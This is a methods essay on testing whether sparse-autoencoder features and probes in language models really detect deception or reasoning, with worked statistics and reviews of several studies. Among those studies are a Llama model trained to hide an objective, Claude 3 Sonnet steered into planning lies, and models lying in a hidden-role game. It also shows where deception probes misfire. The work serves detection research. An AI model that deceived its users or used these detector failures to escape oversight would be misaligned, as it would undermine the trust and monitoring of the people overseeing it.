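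As in the earlier example about money, AUROC would not reveal the problem. Suppose every crime text scores higher than every gardening text and, within a topic, a deceptive text scores higher than an honest one 60% of the time. In a random pair of one deceptive and one honest text, the deceptive one is about crime and the honest one about gardening 81% of the time, and both share a topic 18% of the time. AUROC is then 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.6, or 0.92. If the four combinations of topic and honesty were equally common, it would be 0.55.

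A researcher who cannot balance the texts can still compare deceptive and honest ones within each topic and average the results, if there are enough texts of each kind. Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to prompts, comparing only those with the same task, answer and length. When they pooled all the prompts for a task, most of the apparent relation between a feature and the model's output typically came from differences in answer and length.

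Average effects can hide an interaction, where the effect of deception depends on the topic. Suppose the means were instead 6.0 for deceptive crime texts, 5.2 for honest crime texts, and 0.2 for both kinds of gardening text. The average effects would still be 0.4 for deception and 5.4 for topic, but deception would raise the activation by 0.8 in crime texts and not at all in gardening texts. A label such as "lies about crime" would then fit better than "deception".

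ReLU can also produce an interaction on its own, as in the double-rewrite example. Comparing pre-activations as well as activations can reveal this.

### Uncertainty when texts come in families

Texts from one family share people, a setting and much of their wording, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated texts. Suppose a researcher writes 20 families, each with five paraphrases of one pair, a lie and an honest answer. Within a family, the five pairs give almost the same difference in activation, but the difference varies between families, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.

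If the claim concerns new stories, the confidence interval should use one average difference from each family, because the researcher has tried only 20 stories. This gives a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.87, which includes zero. Treating the 100 pairs as independent gives a narrower interval of about 0.20 to 0.60, which seems to establish an effect. Adding more families would narrow the wider interval, but adding more paraphrases would barely help.

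The researcher can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in measures such as AUROC. This involves drawing whole families at random with replacement, recalculating the measure, and repeating both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results is the estimate of that uncertainty.

Keeping families together also matters when dividing texts into sets. *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for signs of virulence in protein models, reports that its best probe on SAE features had an AUROC of 0.877 when it split the proteins at random and 0.817 when it kept related proteins together, though the second figure has a margin of 0.10.

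### Searching thousands of features

If a researcher searches 65,536 features and none of them is related to the categories, about 66 should still reach p < 0.001 by chance. With 200 texts in each group and independent, normally distributed scores, the top feature would have a Cohen's d of about 0.4, which could look impressive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 65,536 tests, the cut-off becomes about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, which limits the chance of even one false hit to 5%. However, a cut-off this strict can miss weak but real differences.

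The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and is meant to limit the average share of false hits among the features reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times the target share, divided by the number of tests. Every feature up to that rank counts as a hit. *VFUSE* used it to test 12,288 features with a target of 5%.

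Separate development and test sets are a simpler safeguard. If ten features go forward to the test set, the significance cut-off of 0.05 only has to be divided by 10, giving 0.005, and the search no longer inflates the measured differences. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to measure their effects.

These methods guard against chance differences but don't remove confounds. With enough texts, the difference in the crime and gardening example would pass any correction, and it would appear again in a new sample with the same imbalance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives a similar case from a search over 128 candidate features. The feature that best identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency had an AUROC of 0.78, but it normally fires on strings of numbers, often in mathematical notation.

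### Random categories

The researcher can also repeat the whole search with meaningless categories. To do this, they shuffle the "lie" and "honest" labels within each family, find the best feature for the shuffled labels, and repeat these steps 1,000 times. If the best feature for the real labels doesn't score higher than 95% of the best features for shuffled labels, the search has found nothing beyond chance. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this check takes into account that many features fire together.

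The idea has a precedent in TCAV, a 2018 method that Been Kim and colleagues developed mainly for image classifiers. It tests whether a concept such as stripes affects a classifier's decisions, using a direction learned by comparing pictures of stripes with random pictures. Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation with many sets of random pictures and accepted a concept only if its scores consistently differed from chance.

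Random categories are an easy baseline to beat because their texts share no topic or style. A harder comparison uses real categories unrelated to deception, such as letters and advertisements. If the feature separates those categories just as well as it separates lies from honest texts, "deception" is a poor label for it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that beating random controls is informative but far from conclusive evidence of what a feature means. The study matched each SAE feature with the next word that was most over-represented where the feature fired, and accepted the feature if that word was more than four times as common there as usual. All 16 artificial features, such as random directions and scrambled copies, failed this test. But when the study removed 405 accepted features from the model one at a time, only 45% had the expected specific effect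 on predicting the word, compared with 0.5% of other features that fired about as often and as strongly.

### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a more elaborate kind of control called a knockoff. This is an artificial copy of a feature, built to have the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the category. The method has three steps:

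1. Train one classifier on all the real features and their knockoffs together.
2. For each feature j, calculate Wⱼ, the size of the real feature's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
3. Select the features whose Wⱼ is at or above a cut-off t.

If a feature has no association with the category, its Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below −t therefore indicates how many at or above t are there by luck. For a target of 10%, the method uses the smallest t that satisfies

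(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to positive and negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences and an SAE with 32,768 features on the small model Pythia-70M. The method needs more texts than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. The method selected 129 of them, so at most 11 features can have had equally large negative scores.

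The 10% target is an average over repeated studies, so it isn't guaranteed for these 129 features. It also relies on treating the activations as normally distributed, although SAE features are usually zero on most tokens. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features he examined carry no relevant signal, but the method may also miss a useful feature because another one carries the same information. Starting with the most active features could exclude a rare one that fires only on lies. As he acknowledges, the method finds associations, not causes, so if topic were confounded with deception in the texts, it would also select features for topic.

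### A study of concealment and confession

For example, one study posted on an online forum used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The data were 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals the objective and one that admits it. The study compared 65,536 SAE features and reported that 43 were significantly more active on the concealing responses after a Bonferroni correction.

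The study averaged the model's activations over each response before encoding them, so it could have missed features that fire on only a few words. This may explain why it found only 54 features with p < 0.001, fewer than the 66 expected by chance. Many features were probably zero on every averaged response and so could not be tested. But chance cannot explain the 43 features that passed the Bonferroni cut-off, because it would produce fewer than one.

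The write-up also has some errors. It describes a paired test, which would compare the two responses to each prompt, but the published code runs an unpaired one. As a result, fewer features probably passed, because an unpaired test usually has less power when the two responses are similar. The table of features that passed the cut-off of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ also includes one with a p-value above it, 4.47 × 10⁻⁶.

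A more serious problem is that the features may respond to politely evasive wording, whether or not the model is hiding anything. The strongest examples for one feature included stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and those for another often opened by praising the question. The study presents these descriptions of the features only as correlations.

The study has better controls than many such comparisons. It tested the features on a different dataset, about exploiting flaws in a reward model instead of concealing them, and they did not separate the responses there. It also ran the same concealing and confessing responses through the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective.

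| Feature | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |

Any difference in the original model must come from the texts, so wording or content could account for about half of the difference for feature 53054, which is linked to praise. Feature 33404 separates the responses only in the trained model, which makes it the best candidate of the three. But training could also have changed how the model represents certain phrases. Rewriting the pairs so that both responses contain the same stock phrases would help test this.

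## Trying to refute the interpretation

An interpretation of a feature implies predictions about how the feature will respond to texts nobody has tried. If a feature stands for deception, adding "honestly" to a truthful letter should not activate it, and rewording a lie should not switch it off. Searching for texts that contradict these predictions is a harder test than collecting more texts that fit them. Ma and colleagues did this for SAE features that seemed to stand for reasoning. Klein used a related method on probes, measuring how far a score moves when only a nuisance factor changes. Neither studied deception, but both methods would work on a deception feature.

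### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

1. It activates reliably on reasoning in many domains, and much less on other text.
2. It does not activate on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. It stays stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary or tone but keeps the reasoning.

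Reasoning here includes deduction, counterfactual thinking and deliberate planning.

To find candidate features, they compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages of general text, each at most 64 tokens. The reasoning came either from solutions to hard mathematics problems or from answers to general questions about science, puzzles and everyday decisions. They took each feature's maximum activation in each passage and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d between the two sets.

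They repeated this in 22 configurations. The 14 main configurations paired each of the two kinds of reasoning with three layers of Gemma 3 12B, three of Gemma 3 4B and one of a DeepSeek model. Six more used other models, and in the last two they ranked the features by AUROC or firing frequency.

The average d of the top 100 features in the main configurations ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which by convention is a medium to large effect. But the candidates were not very good at detecting reasoning, and in the configuration ranked by AUROC, the top 100 averaged only 0.667. The two kinds of reasoning also produced mostly different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both, so most of the candidates were already doubtful under the first criterion.

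### Inserting words into unrelated text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the single tokens, pairs and triples with the highest average activation in the reasoning passages for each candidate. They inserted these into general text and compared 500 passages with the insertions to 500 without. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting three at the front, scattering three through the passage, or placing one triple at random. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token passage.

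They measured the rise in activation with Cohen's d and classified each feature by the most effective of the eight methods. The last column below pools the 1,400 candidates from the main configurations.

| Class | Effect of insertion | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 18% |
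| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of at least 0.05 | 26% |

Across the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. Across the other eight, 43% to 96% did.

These totals include small effects. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a passage with inserted words outscored one without them only 56% of the time. Requiring at least a medium effect lowers the range in the main configurations to 29–75%. The difference is larger for Gemma 2 2B on general questions, where 43% of candidates responded to insertion but only 8% showed a medium or large effect.

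Using the best of eight methods also makes a positive result more likely, but little of this effect is due to chance. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so an irrelevant feature would reach d = 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts.

A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues do not describe a control with random words. Putting tokens at the front was the most effective method for 70% of the features in the one configuration where they compared the methods. Three loose words at the start of a passage are an odd opening that might activate some features whatever the words are. A fair control would try three random words in the same eight ways and keep the largest effect.

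A feature can also respond to a word without being a detector of that word. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, 90 of the 100 candidates for mathematics responded to insertion, but only 32 got more than half of their activation from their 30 strongest tokens. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But the median across features rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 for the real reasoning passages used to select them.

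To test a feature labeled "deception", a researcher could insert "honestly" or "trust me" into truthful texts about gardening. If the feature's activation rose a lot, that would count strongly against the label, because neither phrase makes a text deceptive. A small rise after inserting "liar" would count against it less, because the word is some evidence that the text is about deception, and even a feature that combines many signs of deception might respond to it a little.

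### Searching for counterexamples

Insertion left 364 context-dependent features in the main configurations. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in all, with the help of the language model Gemini 3 Pro. The search for counterexamples worked as follows:

1. Gemini received the feature's strongest tokens and phrases, along with some strongly activating reasoning passages and the activation at each token. It proposed a pattern that the feature might detect.
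2. It wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating passages that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern.
3. The researchers ran the texts through the model under study. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's highest activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.
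4. They repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early once they had three false positives and three false negatives.
5. Gemini reviewed the results, described what the feature seemed to detect and gave a verdict.

The two thresholds are far apart, so small changes in activation do not count. If a feature's maximum is 600, a false positive has to exceed 300 and a false negative has to stay below 30.

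Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, and it was highly confident that 236 were confounds. It also classified none of the 126 features examined in the other configurations as genuine. Many features seemed to respond to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". Three quarters of the features needed no more than two rounds of search, but this figure covers only 153 features, and the paper does not explain the difference from 248.

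### One feature from start to finish

Feature 4010, from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, was among the top 100 for general questions. Its strongest examples came from simple sums, such as working out how many stamps Lily has left after starting with six and losing one. Inserting the feature's strongest words into general text had little effect, so Ma and colleagues classified the feature as context-dependent.

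Gemini proposed that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to". It then wrote short texts that began with this phrase and described unlocking a door, wiping a table and putting on a coat. The feature's activation on such texts was about 677, roughly as strong as on the sums. When Gemini reworded the problem about Lily's stamps without the phrase, the feature was almost or completely inactive, although the text still involved subtracting one from six.

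This is good evidence that the feature tracks an opening phrase rather than arithmetic or reasoning, but the description of the phrase is probably too specific. According to Gemini, the feature fires on the word "I", so the activation there cannot depend on "need to", which comes later. The feature may respond to "First, I" regardless of what follows. A sentence such as "First, I ate breakfast" would test this.

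The counterexamples for some other features are less convincing. In one false positive for feature 14872, someone looks up the recommended pressure for a car's tyres and tries to work out which tyre is low. This seems to be deliberate planning, which Ma and colleagues count as reasoning. One false negative for feature 1123 only lists uses of machine learning in healthcare, so the paraphrase may have removed the reasoning along with the wording. Human coders working from a written definition could have caught both problems.

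### What zero out of 248 means

A few constructed counterexamples show that a feature does not track reasoning perfectly, but they do not give its error rate on natural text. Over ten rounds, Gemini could write 50 possible false positives. If each had only a 10% chance of succeeding, the search would have an 89% chance of finding at least three. Most features failed much faster, with at least three successful counterexamples of each kind among the first ten attempts. However, Gemini wrote these texts to cause errors, and ordinary text might seldom cause them.

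An error rate requires a fixed set of texts and a count of all results, including failed attempts. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity score is such a rate. They had a language model write the test texts from examples that activate the feature. They left out descriptions of the feature because, in early trials, including them made the new texts less likely to activate it. To estimate false positives, a researcher could run the feature on a random sample of ordinary texts and have coders check those that activate it.

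False negatives are also limited as evidence because a concept may be divided among several features, or a more specialised feature may take over some of its cases. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent. If a "deception" feature does not activate on lies about money, for instance, another feature may be representing those lies. The label "deception" would then be too broad for the first feature, but the model might still represent deception.

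The same language model proposed the patterns, wrote the texts and gave the verdicts. The activation thresholds are an objective check on part of this work, but they cannot show whether a text contains reasoning. Running the same search on a feature whose meaning is already well established would be a useful positive control. If that feature's interpretation also failed, the search would be too strict to tell good interpretations from bad ones.

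Even if every verdict is correct, finding no genuine features in a random sample of 248 is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.2%. The study also did not examine 116 context-dependent features in this way. Its passages were short, so it provides little evidence about features that respond to an argument developed over several pages.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single features selected by comparing two sets of texts. They do not rule out mixed or distributed representations of reasoning. They recommend treating a difference between text categories as a hypothesis that needs further tests.

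*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion about reasoning features. It reports that amplifying them improved results on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. It also presents evidence that the features exist only in models trained to reason. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their own candidate features, accuracy on two benchmarks stayed the same or fell. Both findings can be true, since a feature for the word "wait" could make a model reconsider its answer more often without representing the reasoning itself.

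### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Klein chose one nuisance at a time and measured how much it affected a score, rather than searching for any counterexample to an interpretation. He tested probes, not SAE features, on the following pairs of targets and nuisances. The last two columns show how many nuisance edits two language models judged and what share both accepted.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits judged | Accepted |
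|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words | 1,083 | 68% |
| Online comments | Toxicity | Mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people | 762 and 400 in reverse | 13% and 29% |

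So few of the edits to online comments passed that Klein left that setting out of his main results.

A low acceptance rate does not always mean that the edits were bad. For the restaurant reviews, the judges' decisions could be compared with labels from crowd workers. In a larger sample that deliberately included many failed edits, the workers labeled 83% of the pairs as correct. Filtering by the judges' decisions raised this to 94% but discarded half of the correct pairs. The two judges often disagreed, with a kappa between 0.06 and 0.55 depending on the kind of edit.

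In each setting, Klein trained 70 standard probes on the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and another 70 on those of Gemma 2 9B, using seven layers and ten versions of three simple methods. In the most strongly confounded training sets, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of texts. For example, 90% of the reviews that praised the service also praised the food, and 90% of those that criticised the service also criticised the food.

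He then calculated a normalised shift for each probe:

nuisance shift = average change in score after a nuisance edit / gap in average score between the two target classes

The gap is measured on texts in which the target and the nuisance are uncorrelated. A change is positive if it goes in the direction the training correlation would predict. If good and bad service differ by 2.0 points on average, and rewriting only the comments about food moves the service score by 1.2, the nuisance shift is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. A shift of 1 would mean that changing the food affected the score as much as changing the service.

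The next table includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, within a margin of 0.01.

| Setting | Best AUROC, Qwen and Gemma | Nuisance shift, Qwen | Nuisance shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.966 and 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies | 0.998 and 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Product reviews, negation | 0.992 and 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
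| Product reviews, first person | 0.993 and 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

The problem is clearest in the biographies. With Qwen, 65 of the 70 probes were about equally good at telling surgeons from nurses, but changing the subject's gender moved some probes' scores by 9% of the gap between the occupations and others by 42%. A researcher who looked only at AUROC would have no reason to prefer one probe to another. Placebo edits had much less effect in most settings, with a median absolute shift of 0.01 to 0.06.

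Editing the target did not reveal the problem either. On the restaurant reviews, the most accurate probes all shifted about as expected when the service changed, by 0.84 to 1.19. When the food changed, their shifts ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across the models and training sets. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the convergent evidence was good for each of these probes, but the discriminant evidence varied widely.

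More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to the nuisance. Among probes with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to food. The correlation was +0.38 for Gemma on biographies, where they tended to be more sensitive to gender. These figures are rough because many of the probes were close variants of one another.

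### How the training texts affected the probes

When Klein removed the correlation from the training texts, most of the systematic effect disappeared. For the most accurate probes, the nuisance shift was within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and product reviews. On restaurant reviews, it was still between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen.

An average shift near zero can hide large changes in opposite directions. For Qwen on restaurant reviews, the median net shift was only 0.07 after this training, but the median absolute shift was 0.25. Editing the food comments still raised the service score of some reviews and lowered that of others. The average absolute change is therefore worth reporting alongside the net one.

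The two product-review settings show that the sensitivity came more from the training texts than from ordinary language. Of the two nuisances, first-person words and negation, only negation is naturally linked to negative reviews. Yet when Klein made both equally predictive in training, the median shift was larger for first-person words (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06). A nuisance can therefore have a considerable effect even if only the researcher's texts connect it to the target.

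He also found a way to choose better probes without edits, by calculating AUROC only on texts where the target and nuisance break the pattern in training, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses. On Qwen's biographies, choosing a probe by this measure lowered the nuisance shift from 0.22 to 0.13 and reduced ordinary AUROC by only 0.001. When he also allowed probes with the direction associated with gender removed, the shift fell to 0.03.

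The size of a shift depends on which edits the judges accept, especially for the restaurant reviews. With Qwen, the most accurate probes had shifts of 0.61 to 1.15 on all edits and 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted ones, although their ranking changed little. Each setting also tests only one nuisance variable, so a probe that ignores gender could still respond to the length of a biography or the prestige of a hospital.

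### Applying the measure to a feature

Klein's calculation would also work on an SAE feature, once the researcher pools the feature's activations into one number per text. The numerator is the average change in that number when an edit alters only the nuisance, such as the topic. The denominator is the average for lies minus the average for honest texts in a crossed set.

In the earlier example about crime and gardening, deception raised the feature's activation by 0.4 and the topic of crime raised it by 5.4. If editing a text's topic also changes the activation by 5.4, the nuisance shift is 5.4 / 0.4 = 13.5, which means that changing the topic affects the feature over thirteen times as much as changing an honest text into a lie.

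The disagreement test would expose this feature too. It compares lies about gardening with honest texts about crime. Every crime text in the example scores higher than every gardening text, so the AUROC for deception is 0, down from 0.92 on the original texts.

Searching thousands of SAE features for the one that best separates the researcher's labelled texts can have a similar effect to training a probe on those texts, even though the feature itself does not learn from them. The researcher should choose candidates on a crossed set, or at least check how they rank on texts where topic and deception don't match.

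With an SAE feature, ReLU can make the shift depend on which texts the researcher edits. Suppose the pre-activation is −3 for an honest text about gardening, and that deception adds 4 and crime adds 2. The activations are then:

| | Gardening | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Lie | 1 | 3 |

The average gap between lies and honest texts is 2. Editing the topic of an honest text doesn't change the activation, so the nuisance shift is 0. Editing the topic of a lie changes the activation by 2, so the nuisance shift is 1. A researcher who edited only honest texts would wrongly conclude that topic doesn't matter. Editing both kinds of text and reporting the results separately is better.

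The ratio becomes unstable when the feature barely responds to the target. If the gap between lies and honest texts is 0.01, even a trivial effect of topic will make the ratio huge. Klein avoided this problem by analysing only reasonably accurate probes, and he checked the results by dividing the change by the standard deviation of the scores instead of by the gap. For a feature, the simplest solution is to report the change and the gap as well as their ratio, with the same figures for placebo edits.

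When a nuisance is too hard to edit, the researcher can match existing examples on it instead. To test SAE features in a model of particle events, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) matches events with and without a property on five nuisance variables, including the total charge recorded and the particle's direction. It then recalculates AUROC and keeps a feature only if the score still passes the threshold. For deception, a researcher could match each lie with an honest text of similar length on the same topic.

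## What tests of deception features and detectors have found

### Deception-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

An early set of deception-related features comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues usually searched for such features by running a few prompts about a concept through the model and keeping the features active on all of them. They often dropped features that were also active on contrasting prompts. They reported several features, including ones for secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time and "treacherous turns".

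The texts that activated these features most strongly are mostly about scheming and betrayal. Those for "biding time" include film dialogue in which characters wait years for revenge. Those for "treacherous turns" include forum complaints about companies that won people's trust and then filled their products with advertising. The SAE's training text contained no conversations in the format used with Claude, so these examples are very unlikely to include lies told by the model.

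Templeton and colleagues then clamped some of the features, meaning they held each feature's activation at a chosen value while the model wrote. When they clamped the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activation, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret.

The researchers also tried to correct an untrue answer. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although a model of this kind cannot forget part of its input on request. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Holding that feature at twice its maximum activation made Claude repeat the word and explain that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

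This result came from a single prompt, and the false claim may have been an error about what the model can do rather than a lie. The clamped values were well above any the features reach on ordinary text. The experiments show that the features can change what Claude writes, but not that they cause its ordinary falsehoods.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. They said deception features were to be expected in a model trained on many stories of betrayal, and they thought it more interesting to ask when these features activate. When the team asked Claude about itself, features related to dangerous AI became active, but the team noted that a model might use such a feature to explain that its training had made it harmless.

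### Lies in a game of hidden roles

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labelled as deception activate when a model lies. The test adapts a party game in which most players belong to one faction and a hidden leader belongs to the other. The model receives an invented record of five rounds and learns that it is the hidden leader. In the sixth round, two other players demand to know its faction. If it admits the truth, it will probably lose. The rules forbid lying in speeches but include a note that nobody enforces this.

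All 38 models in the study lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 trials. The main prompt told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the results show that models will lie when a user's instructions favour lying. As DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, the game doesn't measure how often models lie on their own initiative.

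The SAE experiments covered only two of the models. For Gemma 2, the researchers searched the labels of a public SAE for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the deceptive examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The paper gives no firing rates and no comparison with honest players, so the secrecy feature may respond to any game with hidden roles.

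For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers steered more than 100 hand-picked features, including ones for deception, lying, identity and scheming. Each setting ran from −1, which suppresses a feature completely, to +1, which maximises it. They used a version of the game about snails and slugs to avoid political content. The model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, even with a feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at either extreme. Steering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the tool could control at least some topics.

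There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but it also badly damaged the model's writing. Maximising a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies, but those confessions alone would not justify renaming the feature "honesty". Maximising a feature for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered truthfully.

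### Why the labelled features may have stayed inactive

One explanation is that the labels are wrong. A feature labelled "deception and betrayal" might really respond to quarrels or to melodrama.

The labels could also be right but describe something other than the act of lying. "Falsehoods in political speech" naturally describes a feature that responds to articles about dishonest politicians. A model that says "I am a Liberal" uses none of their vocabulary, so the feature should stay inactive. If so, the result is evidence that the feature distinguishes text about deception from a lie in plain words. The game is also an awkward test of lying as Fallis defines it, because a player may not think the norm against false statements applies to a bluff.

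Measuring activations at each token would help decide between these two explanations. The main prompt introduces the game as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and discusses lying several times. If a feature is active on those passages but not on the model's own speech, its label fits and the researcher was looking for the wrong construct. If it is inactive on both, the label is doubtful.

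The SAE may also have no feature for strategic lying. The one for Gemma 2 had about 16,000 features, and Templeton and colleagues thought that even their SAE with 34 million was probably missing most of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model might also represent lying through many features, none of which would get the label "deception". If a probe trained on the model's original activations detected the lies in a well-controlled set of texts and no single feature did, the activations would contain the information, but the SAE would have lost it or split it among several features.

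The steering experiments may have been too weak to stop the lies. Suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing, so turning down the deception features in Llama could not have had an effect if they were as inactive as those in Gemma. Steering can also fail for reasons that have little to do with what a feature detects. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the features behind lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them ruins the model's play. If so, the interventions that produced broken text might have acted on the features behind lying.

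### Insider trading without labels

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a Llama model acting as a stockbroker to trade on inside information. They sorted its responses into those that made the trade, those that found the trade without making it, and all others, which they counted as refusals. They compared average SAE activations for trades and refusals, with separate SAEs for 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters in two-dimensional maps that place similar activation patterns close together.

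However, neither group consists of lies. A model that makes an illegal trade and openly says so has broken a rule without deceiving anyone. The responses also differ in content, because one describes an order for shares and the other declines to place it. The features that differed most between the groups in the smaller model suggest that this is what the maps show:

- quantity fields in structured data
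- securities market regulation
- financial trading transactions
- trade execution code patterns

The paper concludes that unlabelled activations can reveal what labelled features miss. But it used the labelled features to look for lies in a game and the unlabelled ones to separate trades from refusals, so both the task and the method differed. A fairer comparison would use all the unlabelled features to separate honest from dishonest speeches in the same game.

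### False alarms on sarcasm and rehearsed lines

The next two studies tested trained probes rather than SAE features. Both include probes for Llama 3.3 70B that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed in 2025. According to von Klinski and colleagues, one was trained on true facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and another was trained on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They are called the instruction probe and the role-play probe here.

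Gupta and colleagues tested both on their near misses, in which the model says something false or repeats a deceptive line without trying to fool the user. These responses are all honest by their definition, so any response that a probe flags is a false positive.

| Kind of response | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, reciting an actor's line | 87% to 100% flagged | 87% to 100% flagged |
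| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% flagged | 96% flagged |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Under 36% flagged | Under 36% flagged |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to falsehood, role-play or text related to deception rather than to an intention to deceive. They add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their own probes can pick up the topic of deception.

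The high rates are hard to interpret on their own because the paper does not state the score above which a response counted as deceptive, and a lower cut-off would raise every rate. But the cut-off cannot explain why the instruction probe flagged 4% of the peasant's statements and at least 87% of the sarcastic ones.

The low rates may also be less reassuring than they look. The alien's statement about Russia was true, so the probe had no falsehood to flag. In the paraphrase and translation examples, the model adds its own comments, such as a note that the Spanish version keeps the original tone. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over the whole response, so these harmless comments could have diluted the score for the lie. An actor's recital contains only the false excuse, so its score would not be diluted this way. Scoring only the tokens of the repeated lie would show whether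 the probes really treat an actor and a translator differently.

### Falsehoods told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues built a much larger test from role-play. They wrote prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. The final set has 1,486 yes-or-no questions, with between 77 and 135 for each character. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. A language model checked that each pair of answers clearly disagreed, and one of the researchers reviewed the questions by hand.

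In this form, the prompt reveals which answer is true, so the researchers made a second version in which both answers follow the same character prompt. For example, one text has the flat-earther prompt and then says that the Earth is flat, while the other has the same prompt and then says that it is round.

The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing true from false answers on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column covers the compliance test, where the correct sum breaks a formatting rule and the wrong sum follows it.

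| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Same assistant prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
| Role-play probe | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat probe | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
| Chat-format fact probe | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

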